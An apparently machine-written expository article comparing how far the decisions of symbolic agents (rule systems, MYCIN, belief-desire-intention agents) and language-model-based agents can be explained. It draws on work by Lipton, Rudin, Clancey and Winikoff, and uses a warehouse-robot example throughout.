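# Symbolic and generative agents: how far their decisions can be explained

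## Symbolic agents, generative agents and the claimed trade-off

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program or machine that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Its policy is what maps observations to actions, such as a list of rules, a program or a neural network. Most early agents were symbolic, meaning they decided by operating on explicit rules, goals, plans or logical statements that a person can read. The agents that get most of the attention now are neural (the older word is connectionist). Their decisions come from a neural network, a very large set of numbers that a training procedure has adjusted until the outputs are good. A generative agent is a neural agent whose network is a large language model, which has learned from huge amounts of text how to continue a text.

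*Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026) describes symbolic agents as often robust in the situations their designers had foreseen and brittle outside them. Agents built on language models can often handle a new task without training on it, but nobody can read their policy. A common view in the field is that designers therefore have to choose between an agent whose decisions they can explain and an agent that does more. Whether they have to depends a good deal on what "explain" means, which a small invented case can help clarify.

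### Two robots in an aisle

Two warehouse robots meet head-on in an aisle wide enough for one, so one of them has to back into a side bay. In the symbolic version both robots carry the same three rules and apply them in order:

1. A loaded robot goes before an empty one.
2. If both are loaded or both are empty, the robot with less battery charge goes first.
3. If the charge is equal too, the robot with the lower number goes first.

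Robot 1 is carrying a crate and has 60% charge, while Robot 2 is empty and has 35%. Robot 2 backs up, and the log records the loads, the charges and the rule that decided it. A technician can see from the log that Robot 2 backed up because it was empty and Robot 1 was loaded. She can also work out by hand what the robots would have done in other cases. If Robot 2 had also been carrying a crate, the battery rule would have applied, and Robot 2 would have gone first because it had less charge. Her answer is exact because she is using the same policy the robots run.

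She can't tell from the log why the designer put load ahead of battery, whether that was wise, or whether the load sensor was right. If Robot 2 was carrying a crate that the sensor missed, the decision was bad, even though the log accurately shows how it was made.

In the generative version, each robot runs a language model that receives a text description of the scene and can send short messages before the robot acts. Robot 1 sends a message that it has an urgent order and needs to come through. Robot 2 sends back a message that its own errand can wait, then backs up. In the notation of Arunkumar and colleagues, a model with parameters $\theta$ first draws reasoning $Z$ from $P_\theta(Z \mid M, O)$, given its memory $M$ and observation $O$, and then draws an action $A$ from $\pi_\theta(A \mid Z, M)$. Unlike the three rules above, which fit on an index card, $\theta$ typically consists of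 billions of numbers.

The record of this version is longer but in one way easier to follow, because anyone can read the messages and see who proposed what and who gave in. If the model writes out its reasoning (its chain of thought), they can read that too. The engineers can also save every number that the two networks computed.

The messages suggest that Robot 2 backed up because Robot 1 had an urgent order, but they also fit several other policies. Robot 2's model might give way to whoever writes first, to any polite request, or to any message containing the word "urgent", whether or not the message is true. Nobody can tell which policy it followed by rereading the transcript. The saved numbers in some sense contain the answer, but not in a form that anyone can read.

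The technician can run a counterfactual test, which changes one thing and checks whether the decision changes with it. She deletes the urgency from Robot 1's message, keeps everything else the same, and runs Robot 2's model again to see whether it still backs up. She will need many runs, since language models usually pick their words partly at random, and their outputs also shift with the phrasing of the prompt and the sampling settings, as Tang and Törnberg (2026) warn in *Beyond Black-Box Agents*. All these runs answer one question about one encounter, whereas she could work out the symbolic robots' decisions with a pencil for every encounter the rules cover.

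### What counts as an explanation

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a system reaches its decisions. Robot 2's language model is opaque, meaning that engineers can record its computation in full but cannot understand it from the recording. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) state that nobody can directly understand how any reasonably complex deep neural agent maps observations to actions.

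A faithful explanation names what produced the decision, while a plausible one convinces its reader whether or not it is faithful. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives an example of the difference. One research group trained a network to choose actions and a second model to put the strategy into words, using explanations from human players. That training rewards the second model for sounding like a human player, but doesn't tie its words to what the first network computed. The second model's explanations are post-hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them for a system that wasn't built to be readable. A post-hoc explanation can still be faithful, but someone has to check whether it is.

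Lipton also noticed that people may mean any of three things when they call a system "transparent". He wrote about predictive models, but his distinctions apply easily to agents.

*Simulatability*, the strictest criterion, requires that a person can use the inputs and the model to work through every calculation in reasonable time. The priority rules meet it, as the pencil example showed, but the language model cannot.

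*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. In the symbolic version, "loaded" and "battery charge" have one. The generative version's inputs largely meet this standard because they are ordinary sentences, but a single weight in its network has no such meaning.

*Algorithmic transparency* concerns whether anyone can prove that the learning procedure will settle on a unique solution or work on new data. The priority rules have no learning procedure to examine; a designer wrote them, and one can ask her about them. Engineers know every line of the language model's training code, but Lipton's complaint still applies because they can't guarantee in advance what the procedure will yield on a new problem.

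Symbolic form alone doesn't guarantee any of this. Lipton argues that rule-based systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that a compact neural network could be more transparent than an unwieldy rule list. If the warehouse had 4,000 priority rules with exceptions, nobody could hold the policy in their head. For this reason, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of readable models, caps the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them simulatable.

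Still, a big rulebook and a big network fail in different ways. Lipton distinguishes the size of a model from the work that one prediction takes, and a decision tree can be very large yet need little work for each prediction. A balanced tree with 16,384 end points is too large to survey, but each decision takes only 14 yes-or-no questions. The technician can therefore get a short, exact account of any one decision, even though she could never understand the policy as a whole.

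The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats Lipton's senses as nested, so that a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Lipton's own wording doesn't seem to support this. A robot with the single rule "back up if x7 is above 3" is easy to simulate, but it isn't decomposable if nobody remembers what x7 measures, because nobody then understands that part of the rule.

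### Two claims and a chart

The supposed trade-off between explanation and performance combines two claims that need separate evidence. The *readability claim* is that when an agent computes its decisions over readable symbols, a person can explain those decisions from the computation itself. The *performance claim* is that requiring agents to compute this way reduces their performance.

Belief-desire-intention agents, which store their beliefs, goals and plans as readable statements, are the classic example given for the claim that symbolic agents are readable. But Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, write that although early symbolic systems could produce a trace of their inference steps as a basis for explanation, the results fell short of what users needed, because a summary of a system's inner workings is not a sufficient explanation. A log of 900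 correct inferences is faithful but may not help its reader understand the decision.

The claimed trade-off between accuracy and explainability owes much of its familiar form to one chart. It appeared in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), a slide deck from August 2016 for teams interested in joining a programme on explainable AI at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. The chart plotted machine-learning techniques by prediction accuracy and explainability. It showed deep learning with high accuracy and poor explainability, decision trees with the reverse, and the other techniques in between. DARPA planned to fund eight to twelve teams, at roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year each, to develop new techniques that would be more explainable and still perform well.

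The chart had no units on its axes and no dataset behind it, and Gunning's slide labelled it "notional". Gunning and Aha also called it notional when they reprinted it in 2019, and supported it with the observation that the best-performing methods are often the least explainable. Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a later DARPA presentation on the programme's results, kept the label.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) sharply criticizes DARPA's picture of the trade-off. She objects that it did not come from any data and that such a smooth trade-off is atypical when the data have meaningful features. She also questions whether it is fair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 and conclude that readable models are less accurate. Her objections seem right, though DARPA never claimed to have measured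 anything, and the trouble came from readers who mistook a funding pitch for a finding.

Turek reports one result from the programme in which work on explanation improved accuracy. Guided zoom, a technique that grew out of explanation methods, raised a network's accuracy at identifying bird species from 82.3% to 85.0%, with smaller gains on dogs and aircraft. It compares the image evidence behind a classification with the evidence from training and uses the comparison to correct the prediction. The network remained as opaque as before, however, and the claimed trade-off concerns readable policies, which guided zoom doesn't supply.

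Few studies have measured the trade-off, given how long it has been debated. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews a comparison by Johansson and colleagues on 16 biopharmaceutical classification tasks. The best opaque method, the random forest (many decision trees that vote), beat the main readable one by less than 5% in accuracy on average. The same review describes a study of public-policy problems that found no direct trade-off and found that the interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain. *NeuroRule* (2026), on rule sets that explain a neural network, also reports results against the trade-off. But the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) still shows explainability falling as accuracy rises. *Improving Explanations* (2026) calls the question contentious and says it remains open partly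 because interpretability has no objective measure.

These are all classifiers, which make one prediction per input. Agents act repeatedly, and small errors can accumulate, so comparisons of readable and neural policies on the same game are better evidence about agents.

### Rudin's objection

Rudin's target is wider than the chart. She wants people to stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and to use readable ones instead.

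She starts with how people usually explain an opaque model, which is by building a second, simpler model that imitates it. The imitation must be wrong somewhere, because if it always matched the original, the original would be unnecessary. If the two agree 90% of the time, 10% of the explanations are wrong, and a reader can't tell which ones.

This is a good argument against imitations, but it doesn't apply to every statement about a decision. "Robot 2 would have stayed put without the word 'urgent'" is a claim about one encounter, not an imitation of the network. A counterfactual test can show that the claim is true even if the rest of the network remains unexplained.

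Her next premise is that an imitation can closely match a model's outputs while relying on different factors. COMPAS is a commercial risk score that US courts use for bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so an imitation could use race to match the scores well even if COMPAS did not use race beyond those correlations.

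Rudin also disputes the trade-off itself. She says that when the data are structured and the features are meaningful (age, number of prior offences), complex and simple models often perform about equally well. Her main example is a rule list that a learning algorithm called CORELS produced from Florida data. It predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three; otherwise it predicts no arrest. Its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors. Longer forms also leave more room for typing errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of 130-entry forms contain at least one mistake ($1 - 0.99^{130}$).

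COMPAS is weak evidence against neural networks, though. As Rudin notes, experts designed it by hand, and it would probably count as interpretable if its owner did not keep it secret. Her work on electrical grid failures in New York City is better evidence. There the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but interpretable results let the team find and fix errors in the data, which improved the predictions far more.

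Why should accurate readable models exist at all? Rudin's answer is the Rashomon set, the set of all models that do nearly as well as the best one. If $f^*$ is the best model and $\varepsilon$ a small tolerance, it is

$$R_\varepsilon = \{\, f : \mathrm{error}(f) \le \mathrm{error}(f^*) + \varepsilon \,\}.$$

Finite data rarely single out one model, so this set is often large, and a large and varied set probably has a simple member. Rudin hedges this argument with "probably" and "I suspect". *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) states that the trade-off arises when no interpretable model exists within the set of accurate ones. Whether there is a trade-off therefore has to be checked for each task rather than assumed as a general law.

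To find the simple member, CORELS searches for the rule list $f$ that minimises $\mathrm{error}(f) + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{size}(f)$. With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra rule must cut the error by at least one percentage point to be included. Searches of this kind are computationally hard in general, although CORELS finished the Florida problem in under a minute. Rudin concludes that the seller of an opaque model should bear the burden of proof, and suggests a ban on deploying such a model in certain high-stakes decisions when an equally good readable model exists.

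The best reply to Rudin is that her strongest premise needs meaningful features, which language and vision don't supply. A single pixel means nothing, and a word's contribution depends on the words around it. Rudin concedes that sparsity, her usual measure of readability, makes no sense for pixels. She offers a neural network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training images, such as a typical sparrow's head, and adding up the similarities. It was roughly as accurate as the networks it was based on. But the comparison happens in a layer at the end of a deep network, which also learns what counts as similar. A reader can see that the network scored two heads as similar but not why, because the layers before the comparison are as opaque as those of any other deep network.

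The Rashomon argument has even less evidence behind it for open-ended language, because no known simple model, such as a rule list, negotiates in English about as well as a language model does. Lipton warned in 2016 that some arguments against black boxes would rule out any model able to match people on complex tasks. Rudin can answer that few have tried to build a simple alternative, and *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes that complaint about machine learning in general. It also says that the field grew up on low-stakes tasks such as image classification and online advertising, and that high-stakes decisions call for different treatment. But that is an argument about how much opacity society should accept, and requiring explainable models could reduce performance and still be worthwhile.

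Both sides can be right about the warehouse. Deciding which robot backs up based on load, charge and robot number is Rudin's kind of problem, and using a language model there would only add doubt. But if a worker calls out that there is glass on the floor by bay 6, the priority rules don't cover it. A language model may well respond sensibly, but the technician would again have to run experiments to find out why it responded that way.

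### Outcomes that no agent chose

So far the question has been why a single robot took a particular action. When several agents act, their joint outcome also needs explaining, and sometimes nobody chose it.

Robot 2, one of the symbolic robots, is empty and on its way to fetch goods for a late order. Loaded robots keep coming through the aisle, and Robot 2 backs up 30 times in a row. Each time, the log entry correctly and completely records the same reason, that the other robot was loaded. The order misses its truck, although no robot chose that outcome and no rule mentions it. The cause is the load rule combined with that morning's traffic, so a technician who studies one decision at a time will find nothing wrong.

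The classic example is the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of neighbourhoods. Each simulated household follows one readable rule. It moves if the share of neighbours from the other group exceeds its tolerance, and otherwise stays. Fairly mild preferences are enough to sort the whole board into separate blocks, even though no household aims for that outcome.

Tang and Törnberg ran a close variant with 300 agents, half of each type, on a grid of 400 cells. An agent scores its spot by the share of similar neighbours and the share of empty cells nearby, and moves if the score falls below its preference for a homogeneous setting. Segregation peaked when the preference was between 0.5 and 0.6 (on a scale from 0 to 1) and was lowest below 0.1 and above 0.7, so a stronger preference did not always produce more segregation. Agents that want very little mixing are never satisfied, so they keep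 moving and the clusters never settle. Few people would predict this from reading the rule, even though every part of the system is readable. Tang and Törnberg found it through a counterfactual test, changing the preference and running the simulation again.

So even where each agent's decisions are readable, what the agents bring about together may not be. Generative agents make this worse because the investigator no longer has the individual rules to start from. Tang and Törnberg complain that in social simulations with language models as the agents, it is often unclear whether a pattern reflects a social mechanism or an artefact of the prompt or the training data. In the aisle with two language models, even backing up resulted from an exchange in which Robot 1's model sent a request and Robot 2's model accepted it. A different opening message might have sent Robot 1 into the side bay instead.

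## A rule-based agent that answers why it acted

MYCIN was a medical program that researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s. It asked a doctor questions about a patient, worked out which bacteria were probably causing an infection, and recommended antibiotics. It used hundreds of if-then rules that its builders had collected from physicians. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) credits systems like MYCIN with showing that a program could match or beat human experts at a practical task, so readable rules don't seem to have reduced performance much on this narrow job. But such systems were brittle, and people had to collect every rule by hand.

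### Rules without their reasons

MYCIN's rule 9 applied to bacteria that are gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and round. It treated these traits as strong evidence, 0.8 on a scale where 1 is certain, that the organism was *Neisseria*. Programmers assembled the rules from a library of 60 building blocks, each with an English template, so MYCIN could print any rule as a sentence.

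During a consultation, MYCIN also built a record that Scott, Clancey and colleagues call the history tree in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. Each node held a goal, such as identifying an organism, and what MYCIN had done to achieve it: the question it had asked, the rules it had tried, and the clause that failed if a rule didn't apply. When a rule needed a fact that MYCIN didn't yet have, finding that fact became a new goal below the current one.

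A doctor could interrupt MYCIN with the command WHY to move up this tree or HOW to move down it. In a sample session, MYCIN prompts the doctor to enter whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and MYCIN prints rule 37, which uses a hospital origin as evidence of the organism's family. A second WHY brings up the rule that uses the family to identify the organism. When the doctor uses HOW to check the basis for classing the organism as gram-negative, MYCIN prints "You said so" and the number of the question.

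These answers are faithful because MYCIN printed the same rules it ran. William Clancey, who worked on the program, tried to use it to teach medical students. He wrote in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, that the explanations helped students surprisingly little. For example, one rule told MYCIN not to prescribe tetracycline, an antibiotic, to patients under 8. A student who asked for the reason could only get the rule back. The reason is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but MYCIN did not contain this information.

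A program can prescribe correctly without the steps between the child's age and the advice, because those steps are the same for every patient. The physicians hadn't hidden them, and often couldn't readily explain their own rules either. But the omission matters when someone is considering breaking the rule. A doctor has to know that the harm is stained teeth to weigh it against an infection that might kill the child.

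Clancey found the same gap in the order of MYCIN's questions. The program tried rules in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. If a student asked why it brought up alcoholism before steroids, the faithful answer might be that rule 535 comes before rule 543, which wouldn't help the student learn medicine.

Adding the reasons was possible up to a point. Clancey describes a program that restated the data in MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the course of an infection. One such step is that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat into the lungs. But he didn't want to replace the rules with causal steps, because doctors can't directly confirm many of these steps and would diagnose slowly if they always reasoned that way. Explanations also have no natural stopping point. The reasons for the tetracycline rule soon lead into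 the theory of chemical bonding, and how far to go depends on what the person asking already knows.

Bădică and colleagues call a system of this kind a "glass box" for its developers, who can check its reasoning step by step. The qualification "for its developers" is important. Looking back a decade later in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) argued that being a glass box is a relation between a design and the practices of a community, not a property of the system alone.

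### Agents with beliefs, desires and intentions

MYCIN only asked questions and gave advice. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents apply the same idea to programs and robots that act. In this technical sense, a belief is a stored statement about the world, a desire is a goal, and an intention is a plan the agent has committed to.

*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) represents a plan as a triple $(\tau, \gamma, \beta)$. The trigger $\tau$ is an event, such as a new goal. The context condition $\gamma$ is what the agent must believe for the plan to apply, and the body $\beta$ is a list of actions and smaller goals. When an event matches $\tau$ and the agent's beliefs imply $\gamma$, the agent can adopt the plan and start on $\beta$. A smaller goal in the body triggers further plans in the same way.

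Drawn out, these plans form a *goal-plan tree*. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, works with a tree for an agent that wants coffee and has three ways to get it:

- Kitchen coffee is free but poor. The agent needs a staff card, so it first gets its own card or a colleague's, then goes to the kitchen and takes the coffee.
- Office coffee is free and decent. A colleague called Ann has to be in her office, where the agent gets a pod and makes the coffee.
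- Shop coffee is good but expensive, and the agent needs money for it.

At some nodes, the agent has to do everything underneath, in a fixed order or in any order. At "kitchen coffee", for example, it has to get the card, walk to the kitchen and get the coffee. At other nodes, such as "get coffee" and "get a staff card", it picks one option. Winikoff divides these choice nodes into three types. At a *one* node, the agent can choose freely among the options whose conditions hold. At a *sone* node, the options have a fixed order, and the agent takes the first that works. At an *xone* node, only one option can be available at a time.

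### Six reasons, then two

The agent gets its own card, goes to the kitchen and takes a coffee. A colleague's card was also available and the agent had money, but Ann was out. Somebody then asks why it got its own card.

Winikoff's procedure builds the answer from three types of reason, taken from research on how people explain their own choices. The first type is *desires*, the goals above the action in the tree. The procedure leaves out any node where the agent only picks an option, because "I wanted coffee" is less informative than "I wanted kitchen coffee".

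The *beliefs* in an explanation include conditions that the action and the goals above it needed. They also include preconditions of earlier actions, unless the agent had brought them about itself (being at the shop is no explanation if the agent has just walked there). When the agent had a free choice, the procedure also lists the failed conditions that ruled out other options.

*Valuings* are preferences. When the agent makes a free choice, the procedure reports that the agent valued the other available options less than the one it took.

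For the staff card, this gives six reasons. The table puts Winikoff's symbols into words and also shows what happens when the question becomes "why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?"

| Reason | Why the procedure includes it | Still there after "instead of a colleague's"? |
|---|---|---|
| I wanted kitchen coffee | It is the goal above the action | No |
| I had my own card | The action needs it | Yes |
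| A staff card was available | Kitchen coffee needs one | No |
| Ann was not in her office | This ruled out office coffee | No |
| I preferred my own card to a colleague's | Both cards were available | Yes |
| I preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | The agent had money for the shop | No |

The second question is *contrastive*. It asks why the agent did one thing (the fact) instead of another (the foil). Winikoff treats the foil as a filter. Let $A(X)$ be the set of nodes above the action $X$, and $A(F)$ the set above the foil $F$. The first question draws its goals and their conditions from $A(X)$, and the contrastive one draws them from

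$$A(X) \setminus A(F),$$

the nodes above $X$ that aren't also above $F$. When the procedure looks for choices, it puts back the lowest node that $X$ and $F$ share, because that is where the agent decided between them. It also drops the preconditions of earlier actions, on the assumption that somebody who asks about $X$ saw nothing odd in what came before.

The explanation omits the "kitchen coffee" goal and the availability of a staff card because both ways of getting a card fall under that goal. It also omits Ann and the shop, which belong to a higher-level decision. The remaining reasons are that the agent had its own card and preferred to use it.

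How much the foil shortens the answer depends heavily on which foil is used. If the question is why the agent got its own card instead of going to the shop, Winikoff's definitions give all six reasons again. The agent chose between kitchen and shop at the top of the tree, so the filter removes nothing. The answer includes Ann's absence and the preference for one card over the other, although neither has anything to do with the shop.

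People often leave the foil unsaid. In that case the procedure takes every valid foil $f$, meaning roughly an action that the agent could have started on instead, and combines the answers:

$$\mathcal{E}_{X/?} = \bigcup_{f} \mathcal{E}_{X/f}.$$

For the coffee agent, that is the full list of six.

Davies and Esfandiari's *Ex-Plan* also answers contrastive questions about BDI agents ("why X rather than Y?"), using the triggers and conditions in the agent's code and a trace of what the agent did.

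### A preference without a ground

The agent had enough money for good coffee but got the worst coffee on offer. It explained that it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. Most people would guess that it preferred kitchen coffee because it is free, but the explanation doesn't include this. The agent can cite the preference behind its choice, but not the reason for that preference. This is the same as Clancey's tetracycline problem, in a system built more than forty years later to explain its own actions.

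Winikoff notes that a designer can fix this particular case by adding to the tree how each option affects what the agent values. He takes the method from earlier work, which is also the source of the coffee example. *Why Bad Coffee?*, by Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, is named after that example. With this addition, the agent could answer that kitchen coffee costs nothing. That will be enough for many users, but anyone who asks why the agent ranks price above quality needs to find the person who set it up that way.

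The procedure also infers a preference from the agent's choice instead of looking up a stored one. It counts any open option that the agent passed over as less valued. If the agent's code runs the first plan in the file whose conditions hold, "I preferred kitchen coffee" would be a plausible explanation but not a faithful one, because the agent chose the kitchen plan only because somebody typed it first. The *sone* label is meant for this case. With it, the answer leaves out preferences and lists the earlier options that failed. But a designer has to apply the label correctly, and nobody could tell from the answer alone if she hadn't.

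So the beliefs and desires in these answers are easier to check than the valuings. A technician can compare them with the tree and the record of the run. To check a valuing, she has to know how the agent actually chooses between the options open to it.

### Shorter answers, and how people took them

Winikoff tested the procedure first on random trees and then on people. For the first test, his program generated 1,000 trees, each with at least 20 nodes, up to five levels and up to five branches per node. He based these settings on an existing tree for a pancake-making robot. For every action in every tree, the program compared the full explanation with the contrastive explanation for each valid foil.

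Contrastive answers can't be longer than full ones, so the only question was how much shorter they would be. Once the full explanation had more than about ten reasons, the median length of the contrastive one stayed roughly level, so the difference kept growing. Contrastive answers were also substantially shorter for two trees from a competition for BDI systems (an elevator controller and a logistics program). This is good evidence that the answers stay short in large systems, but not that they contain the right reasons, because the evaluation only counted them.

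For the second test, Winikoff recruited people through Prolific, a website for survey participants. They read about two systems, the pancake robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. One group got full explanations, another got contrastive ones and a third got none. Of 161 responses, he removed 30 for failed attention checks and another 27 because the participants' answers to a short and a long measure of trust disagreed too much. That left 104, about 35 in each group. The second filter is a little worrying because it excluded a fifth of the remaining people based on their trust ratings, which the study was meant to compare.

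Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones for both systems ($p = 0.009$ for the pancake robot and $p = 0.042$ for the drone). They also made people more confident that the system had done the right thing, but only in the first two of the six scenarios. Self-rated understanding was higher in only one scenario ($p = 0.041$). This is weak evidence of better understanding, because six independent tests would produce at least one result below 0.05 about 26% of the time ($1 - 0.95^6$) even if contrastive explanations made no difference.

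The comparison with no explanation went worse. Neither kind of explanation gave significantly more trust than none. In two scenarios, people who read a full explanation were significantly less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read nothing. (The medians don't help to settle how large any of these gaps were, because two passages in Winikoff's paper swap the full-explanation medians for the robot and the drone.)

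Winikoff suspects that explanations that are too long or complex put people off, and the texts give this some support. When the robot takes ingredients from the cupboard, the full explanation gives five reasons: it wants to make pancakes, it wants to collect everything it needs, it hasn't collected everything it needs, it hasn't collected the ingredients, and the ingredients are at home. The contrastive version gives only the reason that the ingredients are at home.

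Confidence may also have fallen because the explanations made people think about the decision. In one of the two scenarios where it fell, the drone has agreed to guide a rescue worker and then flies off towards a charging station because its battery is low. A reader who sees the drone's reasons might fairly wonder whether it should have abandoned the worker. Prompting such thought is one purpose of an explanation, but the study can't separate this effect from mere annoyance at a long list.

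The wording also makes the comparison harder to interpret. In both scenarios where the drone delivers supplies, the full explanation refers to a task of *guiding* the rescue worker, which looks like a slip. The contrastive versions leave that line out, so it may have lowered trust in the full explanations for reasons unrelated to their length.

All participants also chose between the two kinds of explanation. They preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two. Winikoff attributes one of the contrastive explanation's two losses to a badly chosen foil. In that scenario, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation was that it had a spatula. This explains why the robot didn't toss the pancake in the air, but someone wondering why it flipped the pancake at that moment would want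 to hear that the first side was ready, and the filter had removed that reason.

Hardly anyone would ask about most of these actions, either. Wang and colleagues surveyed 33 people about a kitchen robot that behaved unexpectedly, for instance by opening the dishwasher before it fetched the cups. Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale roughly tripled the odds that a person wanted an explanation. Participants rated explanations built on the key circumstances (the robot can't open the dishwasher with its hands full) at 4.4 out of 5 for usefulness. Longer lists of the robot's current beliefs got 3.9, and explanations that gave only the overall goal got 1.6. These results suggest that when an action puzzles people, they want to know which circumstance made the difference. This fits Winikoff's result, though the sample was small and academic.

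Winikoff's study did not test preferences, since none of its twelve explanations contains a valuing. An earlier survey by Winikoff and Sidorenko, reported in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, suggests that preferences matter to readers. It found that people were particularly likely to prefer explanations that contain valuings, and that explanations with a single reason were too short.

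None of this measures whether anybody understood the agents. Trust is a feeling about a system, and more trust was appropriate in this study because both systems were behaving sensibly. An explanation that raised trust just as much in a faulty robot would be dangerous. People can also rate their own understanding highly and be wrong. A proper test would ask them to predict what an agent will do. For example, someone who understood the coffee agent should be able to work out that if it loses its own card and nothing else changes, it can still get into the kitchen with a colleague's.

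Winikoff cites one study that comes closer to such a test, in which Omeiza and colleagues gave people explanations of a self-driving car's behaviour. Contrastive explanations didn't significantly improve understanding, but they did make people better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss.

### When the reason is another agent's message

BDI agents that work together usually send each other messages in a formal language, and the same kind of explanation can include these messages. In Jason, a platform for programming BDI agents, a message has a sender, a receiver, content and a label for what the sender is doing. The label *tell* marks a statement that the receiver should believe, *achieve* marks a request to bring something about, and *askHow* marks a request for one of the receiver's plans.

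When an agent called ag3 tells another agent that there is an alliance, the second agent stores the belief `alliance[source(ag3)]`. If it later acts on this belief, its explanation can name ag3 as the source, much as MYCIN could answer "You said so". Anyone who wants to know more can then ask ag3.

The two warehouse robots from the earlier example could work like this. Robot 2 backs up because it believes that Robot 1 is loaded, and it believes this because Robot 1 told it so. Robot 1 sent the message because its load sensor was on. If the sensor was faulty, three questions are enough to find the fault without an experiment. But this chain of reasons explains only one decision, so it wouldn't reveal why Robot 2 backed up thirty times in a morning. Yan (2025), in *Engineering Inter-Agent Explainability in BDI Agents*, also calls the existing work on explanations between agents limited.

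Dennis and Oren point out that BDI programs allow formal guarantees about what they will do, but a person who wants to know why one of them acted must work through plans and subplans while keeping track of its internal state. In a 2022 paper, they propose a dialogue instead. The person and the agent each start with their own version of what happened, including the events, beliefs and plans, and reveal it bit by bit until they find a difference or establish that there is none.

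Suppose a user can't understand why the coffee agent went to the kitchen. She assumes Ann was in her office, but the agent had a stored belief that Ann was out. A full explanation lists that belief as one of six facts, while the dialogue leads her to it because that is where her account differs from the agent's. The dialogue can also reveal the agent's mistakes. If Ann really was in her office, the user has discovered that the agent's belief was wrong, and its rules and plans don't need fixing.

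This approach addresses a weakness in Winikoff's method, which needs a foil and has to guess when the user doesn't supply one. In a dialogue, the user's own expectations come out along the way. The price is her time. (Explaining a whole plan for several robots raises further difficulties, which the next section takes up.)

### A language model as interpreter

Few users want to type formal messages, so *ChatBDI* (Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, 2025), which is built on top of Jason, puts a language model between the user and the agents. The agents still decide using their beliefs and plans, and the model only translates. Another agent passes messages back and forth, and it can give existing agents the plans they need for this without changes to their source code.

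The language model first classifies the user's message, for example as a statement or a request. The system then uses embeddings to compare the message with the receiving agent's existing beliefs and triggers. Embeddings are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. If nothing is close enough, the user sees that the agent hasn't understood. Otherwise the model adapts the closest match to the user's sentence. A remark that there is a bid of 255 euros for a flight from Paris to Athens on 15 December becomes `bid(flight, december, 15, paris, athens, 255)`, and the agent handles it like any other message.

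A technician can still inspect the agent's plans, its beliefs and every formal message, but the model's translation is opaque. In *Let Me Talk to You!*, a fuller paper on the same system, Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando list the risk that the model distorts what the agent intends. Mistakes in translating the user's words for the agent could be worse. If the model labelled the remark about the flight as a request to achieve something, the agent might take on a new goal when it should only have noted a fact. It could then accurately explain an action that nobody had asked for. The mistake would at least be easy to find by comparing the user's sentence with the formal message.

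ChatBDI can also explain an agent's plans. The user names an event, the agent returns its plan for that event, and the language model describes the plan in ordinary English. This explains less than Winikoff's procedure does. The user learns how the agent handles such events in general, but not which beliefs it held or which other options it had on a particular occasion. The description is also a neural network's paraphrase, which may be fluent but wrong. The plan itself is a few lines of code, so someone who can read it can check the paraphrase against it.

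A language model can take on more of the work by writing new plans while the agent is running, as *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents* (2025) describes. This could help with the brittleness that has troubled rule-based systems since MYCIN. The new plans are in the same readable notation as the old ones, so the agent can still report which plan it followed and which beliefs made the plan apply. But there is no expert author to ask for the reasons behind a new plan, whereas Clancey could ask a physician why children shouldn't have tetracycline.

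## Plans for teams of robots: correct, checkable and still hard to follow

The warehouse robots from the first example worked out who should go first only after they had met. A central planner can instead work out every route before any robot moves. Researchers call this *multi-agent path finding*. Each robot has a start and a goal on a grid, and at every time step it moves to a neighbouring cell or waits. Two robots may not be in the same cell at the same time. They also may not swap cells in one step, because they would have to drive through each other.

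Suppose the floor has four columns, A to D, and three rows, 1 to 3. Robot 1 has to get from A2 to C2, and Robot 2 from B1 to B3. Each could do this in two moves, but then both would be in B2 at time 2. In the following plan, Robot 2 waits for one step:

| Time | Robot 1 | Robot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A2 | B1 |
| 2 | B2 | B1 |
| 3 | C2 | B2 |
| 4 | C2 | B3 |

Anyone can check this plan by reading down the table. But 30 robots form 435 pairs, so a plan with 50 time steps would take 21,750 comparisons. A computer can do that almost instantly. Almagor and Lahijanian (2020) point out in *Explainable Multi Agent Path Finding*, though, that a human supervisor may have to approve the plan first in air traffic control or a warehouse for hazardous materials.

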